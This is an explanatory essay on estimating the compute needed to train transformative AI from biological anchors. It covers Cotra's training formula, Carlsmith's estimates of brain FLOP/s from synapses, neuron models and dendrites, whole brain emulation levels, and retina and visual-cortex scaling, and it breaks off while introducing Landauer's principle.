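# Estimating the compute needed for human-level AI: brain FLOP/s, compute per unit of experience, and training horizon length

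## The estimate and its parts

Some forecasters predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a human, then working out when a company or government could pay for it. They take their starting figures from the human brain because it is the only working example of such a system, and they call the quantities they borrow from biology "biological anchors".

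The best-known estimate of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report written at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra's target is a transformative model, a single trained model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing and AI, splits her question into how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and how likely it is that someone could afford that much in a given year. Affordability depends on the price of computing, improvements in algorithms and how much developers will spend, all of which have trends that a forecaster can extend. The training requirement has no such trend, and Epoch AI considers it much the harder question.

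### Computation, models and training

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP counts a total, as litres count water in a tank, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate, as litres per second measure the flow from a tap. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 1e18 FLOP. (The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

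The models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a simple network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input, so doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the compute needed to run it.

Training sets a model's parameters. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, describes it as a massive amount of trial and error. To build a program that tells dogs from cats, a developer feeds a network a million labelled photographs, and the training program adjusts the network a little after each one. In gradient-based training, the standard method, the program calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, then moves them all slightly. Developers use reinforcement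 learning when there is no labelled answer to copy. The model acts, for instance in a game, and receives a numerical reward. The algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely.

Once training ends, the developer can run the model with its parameters fixed. Training happens once, but every run of the model takes further compute, and the amounts needed for training and for running can differ enormously. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many past training runs, help predict how much compute training will take. They relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the compute used to train it.

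### Forecasts from the brain's running speed

Older forecasts estimated only the compute needed to run a human-level AI, not the compute needed to train one. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes the method as estimating the brain's computational capacity, extending the trend in processor speed, and finding the year when processors reach that capacity. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting project, credits the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

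Moravec twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, by his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He first put it at about 1e12 operations per second, and in 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he raised the figure to 1e13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 1e14 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. The date for a cheap machine hardly moved between the second and third estimates because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed.

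In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2e16 calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 of computing to reach it around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved his brain estimate but kept the 2023 date. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he believed, even a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only a little over three years.

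The choice of machine matters more, because a supercomputer reaches a given speed long before a desktop does. This explains some of the confusion over what these forecasters predicted. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2010 as the date of Moravec's 1988 forecast, which fits a supercomputer. His own history gives the later dates, which are for a machine that an ordinary laboratory could buy. Legg forecast the arrival of human-level AI itself. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he named 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his distribution, with a 90 percent range from 2018 to 2036. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he still expected it around 2028. The AI Futures forecasters think these old predictions have held up surprisingly well compared with what most contemporaries would have said.

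Human-level AI would also need software. Kurzweil called brain-level hardware necessary but not sufficient, and in *Scientific American* (2008) he predicted the hardware for around 2020 and mastery of the software for 2029. Moravec predicted a longer gap. In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected cheap machines to have the hardware in the 2020s, while in his article *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines of about that power to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

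In an investigation for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. In 2020, Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, ran at roughly 4e17 FLOP/s, or 400 times as fast. By Carlsmith's estimate, the hardware was already sufficient, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person.

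### From running cost to training cost

Developers now obtain such programs mostly by training them, so Cotra asked how much compute the training would take. Moravec had already recognized that training a program and running it can take different amounts of compute. In a 1998 chapter preview, he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would work through large sets of training data and copy the results into every robot sold.

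The guess of a thousandfold turned out to be low. Running compute is a rate and training compute is a total, so comparing them requires a length of time. Suppose a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity. By then the brain has performed 1e24 FLOP, which the Fugaku supercomputer could do in a month. If machines learned as efficiently as children, basing the forecast on training compute instead of running compute would have changed it little.

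Neural networks need far more experience than people do to learn a skill, at least with the methods available to Cotra. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read at normal speed. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, while a human professional trains for a few years. Evolution may have given infants a built-in grasp of faces, objects or the structure of language, which a network has to acquire from data. Larger networks also need more examples, which widens the gap, and Cotra expected a transformative model to be far larger than GPT-3. Some skills require still more experience, because the model may have to work for hours or months before there is any result to learn from.

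These considerations led Cotra to central estimates of about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must work for each piece of feedback. That is 7 to 14 orders of magnitude more than the computation in a human upbringing. A machine running at 1e16 FLOP/s, the speed she assigned to the finished model, would need about 30 million years to perform even the smaller amount. A developer would spread the work over many machines but would still have to pay for all of it.

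### The formula

Cotra multiplies these costs together:

**Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Cotra's central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | computation per unit of experience | FLOP per subjective second | about 1e16 |
| H | experience needed for one data point | subjective seconds per data point | anywhere from 1 to 1e9 |
| P | size of the model | parameters | about 3e14 |
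| K, α | constants that turn size into an amount of data | K × P^α is a number of data points | 1,700 and 0.8 in a worked example |

The units cancel as they should. FLOP per subjective second, times subjective seconds per data point, times data points, leaves FLOP.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much experience as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. Defined this way, F does not depend on how fast the model runs. A model that performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads 1,000 times as fast has the same F as the brain. Cotra set F one order of magnitude above her estimate for the brain to allow for human engineering being less efficient than natural selection.

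A data point is one unit of feedback that shows whether a change to the model helped. H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the average amount of experience needed to produce one data point. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so its H is about a second or less. If the only way to judge a model were to let it run a business for a year, H would be a year. Karnofsky notes that a million tries at a task that takes an hour require far more compute than a million tries at a task that takes a second. All else equal, they require 3,600 times as much.

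The last part, K × P^α, is a scaling law for data. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

Cotra's own small example puts the parts to work. She estimated the cost of training a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She took H as one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds, and assumed a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F at 1e11 and P at 3e9. The scaling law then asks for 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10 data points, and the product of all the factors is about 2e25 FLOP. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar that comes to $200 million. (Anyone who repeats the sum from her text should know that the printed line has 1e11, the value of F, where P belongs. With that number the answer would be about 17 times too high.)

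### How an error reaches the total

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 100 FLOP per subjective second, H is 10 subjective seconds, K is 2, P is 10,000 parameters and α is 0.75. Then P^α is 1,000, so the model needs 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 data points, and training takes 100 × 10 × 2,000 = 2,000,000 FLOP.

| Change | New total, in FLOP | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| F ten times larger, P unchanged | 20,000,000 | 10 |
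| H ten times larger | 20,000,000 | 10 |
| K ten times larger | 20,000,000 | 10 |
| P ten times larger, F unchanged | about 11,000,000 | 5.6 |
| F and P both ten times larger | about 112,000,000 | 56 |
| α 0.85 instead of 0.75 | about 5,000,000 | 2.5 |

On its own, an error in F, H or K changes the total by the same factor, and an error in P changes it by a slightly smaller factor. But Cotra derived P from F, reasoning that networks of a given design perform a roughly constant amount of computation per parameter. An error in F therefore affects both the compute per subjective second and the amount of data. In her numbers, a tenfold rise in F raises the total about a hundredfold. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's earlier estimates, a tenfold error about the brain produced only a tenfold error in the answer.

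Because the factors multiply, their errors add in orders of magnitude and can cancel. With P held fixed, an F ten times too high and an H ten times too low give the right total, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the inputs are right. Independent errors should partly cancel. Suppose that F, H and K have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that P moves with F. In the toy model, an error in F then counts 1.75 times, so the standard deviation of the total is √(1.75² + 1² + 1²) = 2.25 orders of magnitude. Simply adding the three uncertainties would give 3.75.

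Unlike errors in the other parts of the estimate, an error in the exponent α has a larger effect when the model is larger. Setting α too high by 0.1 multiplies the toy total by 2.5, but at 3e14 parameters it multiplies the total by 28.

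## Counting the brain's operations

The factor F in Cotra's formula starts from an estimate of the brain's computation per second, for which she drew on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He relied most on what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

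### Three meanings of "the brain's FLOP/s"

People use "brain FLOP/s" to mean the computation a machine would need to do the brain's tasks, the computation it would need to simulate the brain's biology, or the number of operations the brain itself performs. Carlsmith set out to estimate the first. By his definition, a machine matches the brain at a task if it turns the same inputs into equally good outputs, for instance by reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The machine does not have to work like a brain or be conscious.

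The computation needed to simulate the brain's biology would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, but it can be far more than those tasks require. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics chip that has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

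The chip has a correct operation count because its designers built it to perform floating-point operations, but the brain may not have one. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge across the river is a steel one. By working out how many bricks could do the job of each steel part, a builder might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not what the smallest sufficient number is. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "really" equivalent to.

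### From synapses to FLOP/s

The brain has about 1e11 neurons. A neuron receives most of its signals through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, where a spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The typical size of that effect is the synapse's weight.

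Carlsmith's main simplification is that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. This gives him a sum with four parts:

**Total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling**

One way to estimate the compute for synaptic transmission is to multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the FLOP needed for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 1e14 and 1e15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

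The firing rate is harder to pin down. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but the electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. The brain's energy supply sets a tighter limit. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, combined several kinds of evidence into a range of 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1, which gives:

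- low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1e13 spikes arriving at synapses per second
- high: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 1e15

Using 2 spikes per second instead would only double the high figure. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which Carlsmith considers too high.

His low figure is 1 FLOP per spike. A spike either arrives or does not, so the model only has to add the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. His high figure is 100 FLOP per spike. This covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for other complications, such as random chemical release at synapses. Synaptic transmission then takes between 1e13 × 1 = 1e13 and 1e15 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

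### Firing decisions and learning

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The compute this takes can't be neglected, even though the brain has at least 1,000 synapses for every neuron. Simulations usually update every neuron at every time step, often 1,000 times a second or more, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike per second, so the higher update rate roughly offsets the smaller number of neurons.

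The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model used. The ReLU, a unit in many artificial neural networks, needs the least. It outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns of real neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the flow of ions through the membrane, and its simplest version ignores the neuron's shape. Carlsmith also estimated the compute for two far more detailed models.

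| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 per 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 per 1 ms | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, without the neuron's shape | 120 per 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed neuron model | about 2e7 per 1 ms | about 2e10 | about 2e21 |
| Detailed model with branching dendrites | perhaps 1e10 per 1 ms | perhaps 1e13 | perhaps 1e24 |

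Carlsmith chose the ReLU for his low figure and Hodgkin–Huxley for his high one, so his range for firing decisions is also 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He expects many computational neuroscientists would consider even Hodgkin–Huxley more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

For learning, he allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the neurons it connects, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The experts he consulted said that gradient-based training roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. A model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse has several interacting variables so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30.

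Many of the physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appear or disappear over two weeks. Slow changes could still take a lot of compute, because they might depend on fast-changing quantities that the synapse has to track. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

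Adding the three budgets gives 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too uncertain for a factor of three to matter much. He began with one FLOP per spike and then checked how much extra would cover the other processes, so the agreement between the three ranges is not independent confirmation. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 1e15, which is also the figure in his overall conclusion. That conclusion also draws on three other methods.

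### The choice that moves the answer most

The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for one order of magnitude of the range, and the FLOP per spike accounts for two. The choice of when to count a synapse's operations is less visible but matters more. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With 1,000 steps per second, updating 1e14 to 1e15 synapses takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the estimate at one FLOP per spike.

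Carlsmith argues that a synapse whose weight is not changing needs no computation between spikes. Current AI hardware often wastes operations on multiplying by zero, but he sees that as an engineering problem. Some simulators already avoid it. For example, the simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Carlsmith's argument is weaker if a synapse's internal chemistry keeps changing between spikes in ways that affect what the brain learns.

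The choice of neuron model can change the estimate even more. Replacing a ReLU with the deep network in the table raises the total by eight orders of magnitude, so the debate over how much detail to include is mostly about single neurons, especially their dendrites.

### Dendrites and the single neuron

Dendrites can process signals themselves, but the simplest models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and one set of recordings from living animals found them spiking five to ten times as often as the cell body. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which calcium channels let a dendrite compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A single unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do this.

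Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that nonlinear processing in dendrites need not add much computation. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, takes 10, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one such function uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more branching subunits than inputs, so even in the extreme case the computation grows only about elevenfold.

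This argument assumes that the model already uses FLOPs for every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts FLOPs only for spikes, and he concedes that the difference matters. If 1,000 inputs each fire once a second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes one FLOP. If the model also has to update 100 or 1,000 dendritic subunits every millisecond, the total could be 100 or 1,000 times larger.

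The strongest evidence for a much larger number comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who measured a neuron's complexity by finding how large a deep network they needed to imitate it. They fit the network to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, rather than to a living cell, and fed the model random synaptic inputs. A network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer predicted the model's spikes to the millisecond, scoring 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It also accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

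Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run the larger network. The simulated neuron has 1,278 synaptic inputs. For each millisecond of output, the first layer needs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications, where 35 is the number of time steps it takes as input. The other six layers together need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, so the total is nearly 2e7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. Simulating 1e11 neurons would therefore take 2e21 FLOP/s. In Cotra's formula, increasing F from 1e15 to 1e21 would raise the training requirement by about eleven orders of magnitude, because P rises with F.

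Carlsmith gave several reasons not to rely on this figure. It came from a single study, unpublished at the time, whose authors expected that a smaller network might do the same job. They also required very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage, and nobody knows whether the brain's tasks depend on that precision. Also, a system does not have all the abilities of whatever is needed to predict it. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot perform the same computations. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing neurons directly by trying to teach a real one something their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons have far more computing power than simple models imply. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

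Later studies support both lower and higher estimates. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the imitation was nearly as good with four layers as with seven. But removing three later layers would cut compute by only about a fifth if the others kept their size, because the first layer performs most of the computation. The paper's own four-layer network had 31 million parameters, compared with 9.2 million in the original, mainly because it used finer time steps. The compute needed to imitate a neuron therefore depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem.

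Human neurons may also be harder to imitate than those of the laboratory animals that supply much of the data. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. At every depth tested, networks of the same width predicted the human cell less accurately, which the paper attributes to its larger, more complex dendrites and the stronger nonlinear effects of its NMDA receptors. This suggests a higher estimate of the brain's compute, but not how much higher, because the comparison doesn't show how much larger a network would have to be to predict the human cell equally well.

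*Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports a neural network that closely matched the spike times of detailed layer 5 models. For circuits of 50 cells, it ran more than a thousand times faster than conventional simulation, and the researchers predicted a hundred-thousandfold speed-up for 5,000 cells. These speed-ups are only a loose guide to the FLOP saved, because neural networks are also better suited to modern chips. Still, the result suggests that a computer can reproduce much of a neuron's behaviour without solving all its biophysical equations.

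Much of the disagreement is about what a model of a neuron has to predict. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a small two-layer network accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, compared with 82 percent for a single-layer network. They predicted average firing rates, while Beniaguev and colleagues predicted individual spikes to the millisecond. If the brain mostly uses firing rates, the smaller model, which needs less compute, may be enough.

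Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are sufficient in many parts of the brain but not all. Owls, for example, locate sounds using neurons that detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. But in one large simulation, changing a single spike reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that constantly shifts spike timing, so they probably do not depend on exact timing everywhere.

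### Glia and chemical signals

Neurons share the brain with a roughly equal number of other cells, most of them glia. Researchers long regarded glia as mere support, but some clearly do more. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes keep track of evidence that the animal's current actions are not working, and then trigger a change in behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that glia process information but doubts that they add much to the total. If modelling each one took as much compute as modelling a neuron, the total would at most about double. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which is evidence against glia doing most of the computing. However, astrocytes may have far more connections than neurons do, so a count of cells could understate their contribution.

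He makes a similar argument about chemicals that spread through the space between cells. These chemicals strongly affect behaviour, but they act slowly and on whole groups of neurons. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, the larger of these molecules. Modelling such slow, rare and imprecise signals should take less computation than modelling 1e13 or more synaptic events per second.

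Electrical synapses, which connect neurons directly, fit this argument less well because they are fast and may need updating at every time step. Unless they are about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses, they could account for most of the compute in an estimate that counts operations at chemical synapses only when spikes arrive. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, which is a weaker reason than he has for leaving out glia.

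### Reasons to expect a smaller number

Modelling every neuron may be excessive. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that many neurons carry the same information. One explanation is that neurons are unreliable, so the brain needs many of them to represent a quantity that a digital computer can store as a single number. The brain also had to be made of cells, within tight limits on energy and volume, and it evolved through changes to existing brains rather than a fresh design. But experimenters usually give animals very simple tasks, and harder ones might use more of a circuit's capacity.

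A few small circuits can be modelled with little biological detail. About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move a crab's stomach, and Hodgkin–Huxley models that ignore the neurons' shape reproduce those rhythms well. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit and found that very different settings produced similar behaviour. But Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that most such models still cannot reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of activity. The circuits that researchers have explained with simple models may also be the ones that happen to be simple.

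Artificial networks offer a different kind of evidence, because they perform complex tasks with very simple units. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that the internal activity of networks trained only to recognise speech predicted spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys, in time windows as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, the networks accounted for essentially all the variation that any model could explain. Simple units can evidently arrive at some of the same intermediate results as neurons, though this does not show that they could do everything else those neurons do.

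Carlsmith finds the arguments for a smaller budget stronger than those for a larger one. He acknowledges that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. Experts often differ in where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out.

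### Whole brain emulation

People who want to copy a particular brain, with its memories and habits, can leave out less detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal workings at some level, from a simulation that reproduces only its outward results. It estimates the compute needed for emulation at different levels of detail by multiplying the number of things to track by the FLOP per update and the updates per second.

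| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Spiking network | individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | also ion concentrations, currents and voltages inside neurons | 1e22 |
| Metabolome | also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e25 |
| Proteome | also concentrations of proteins and gene activity | 1e26 |
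| Single molecules | also the positions and random behaviour of molecules | 1e43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates span 28 orders of magnitude. The lowest equals Carlsmith's central figure, but it comes from tracking 1e8 groups of neurons instead of every neuron. Carlsmith's method is more like their spiking network estimate, which assumes 1e15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second. (Carlsmith points out that these inputs multiply to 1e19, not the printed 1e18.) Counting the 10 FLOP only when a spike arrives, once a second, would give 1e16, which is within his range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the assumed update rate per synapse.

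An emulation can ignore fine detail only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events at a larger scale do not depend on the details of events at a smaller one. Computers have it, since an engineer can predict what a program will do without following the currents in each transistor, but turbulent fluids do not. At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their report, participants in an informal poll tended to favour a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, or 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two thought that a simpler model might do, and two thought that early emulations might have to track the states or locations of protein complexes. The participants had an interest in emulation and were aiming to copy brains, so the poll is weak evidence about the least computation needed to match a brain's abilities.

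One of them, Randal Koene, later said that the workshop's report had not dealt with the hardest part of the problem. In *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he objected that the report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not explain how to work out the rules by which an unknown component turns its inputs into outputs. Without those rules, nobody can tell which details matter. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report substantial progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and building emulations, but their definition of an emulation still refers to "a chosen level of biophysical detail".

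A complete working model of even a simple nervous system would help to show how much detail a simulation needs, because researchers could remove details one at a time and see when its behaviour changed. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious candidate because it has only 302 neurons and researchers had mapped its wiring by 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

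## Checking the brain estimate by other routes

Any estimate that starts from synapses and spikes depends on guesses about which details of a neuron matter. Carlsmith tried three other methods to avoid these guesses. His functional method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate, his limit method calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and his communication method compares the signal traffic inside brains and computers.

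### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. It sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve, which has roughly 1 million fibres, each from one ganglion cell. Neuroscientists understand the retina's circuitry unusually well, and Moravec knew from his work on robot vision how much computing a machine needed for a similar job.

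He treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience, a robot needed about 100 calculations for one such detection. People stop seeing separate images at about ten frames per second, so he allowed ten detections per second for each fibre:

1e6 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec then scaled up by weight. He put the retina at 0.02 grams, which makes a 1,500-gram brain 75,000 times as heavy. He rounded this to 100,000 and got 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

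The scaling factor depends on what one counts and whose measurements one uses. Sarpeshkar puts the retina at 0.4 grams, which cuts the factor to about 4,000. The brain has perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to 1 million times as many synapses. Depending on the factor chosen, Moravec's figure for the retina implies 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain.

Moravec also left out much of what the retina does. It adapts to different light levels, anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Neural networks that predict the firing of ganglion cells need far more computation than he allowed. A 2019 network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, based on salamander recordings, takes about 2e10 FLOP per second of output. Most of this goes on processing the image, and many cells can share that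 work. If 2,500 cells share it, the network needs about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e13 for a human retina. The figure per cell is about 200 times higher if only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment share the work. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, based on primate cells, implies about 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina.

With the same scaling factors, these networks imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 is too low. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be this large, and predicting every spike may take much more computation than extracting the useful information from an image. He would also be surprised if the functions Moravec left out took 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as edges and motion.

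The retina is also not a typical piece of brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and it has fewer connections and less feedback, so the rest of the brain might do more computation per cell. Moravec argued the opposite, that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much for survival.

### Scaling up from the visual cortex

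The visual cortex, which processes the signals that arrive from the eyes, invites a comparison with image classifiers. These networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people can. Their internal activity also predicts the firing of neurons in the visual cortex as well as or better than earlier models did, though still not very well. Carlsmith's middle estimate uses EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that its designers optimised to need little computation:

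1. EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so keeping up with them takes 1e10 FLOP/s.
2. Human vision copes better with unusual or altered images. If matching it takes 100 times as much computation, the requirement is 1e12 FLOP/s.
3. The visual cortex contains roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If it devotes 1 percent of its capacity to classifying images, that is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the capacity of the whole brain.
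4. Dividing 1e12 by 0.1 percent gives 1e15 FLOP/s, and dividing it by 0.01 percent gives 1e16.

Two of these inputs are guesses. The factor of 100 has some support, because the classifier BiT-L, which handles unfamiliar photographs better, uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. The 1 percent has much less support. Carlsmith gets estimates as low as 1e13 and as high as 3e17 by changing both guesses. A different task would also change the answer. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects within an image, uses 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2.

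It may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex classifies images. In mice, the neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Better data would not provide that fraction, because a wheelbarrow does not do part of what legs do.

The choice of skill matters too, because brains are very inefficient at some tasks. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head occupies a great many neurons, while a computer can do it in one FLOP, so scaling up from mental arithmetic would give a figure that is far too low. Recognising objects is a fairer test, since animals have always had to spot food and predators. In 2019, Eric Drexler scaled up from other skills and got lower numbers. He matched a speech recogniser that ran on 1e9 FLOP/s to at least 0.1 percent of the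 brain, which implied at most 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation system implied about 1e13 FLOP/s.

### A ceiling from the brain's energy supply

The limit method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, instead of a comparison with software. A machine that erases one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of its surroundings in kelvins. An operation erases information when its inputs can't be worked out from its output. For example, 58 + 23 and 60 + 21 both equal 81, so a machine that keeps only the 81 has erased the information about which numbers it added.

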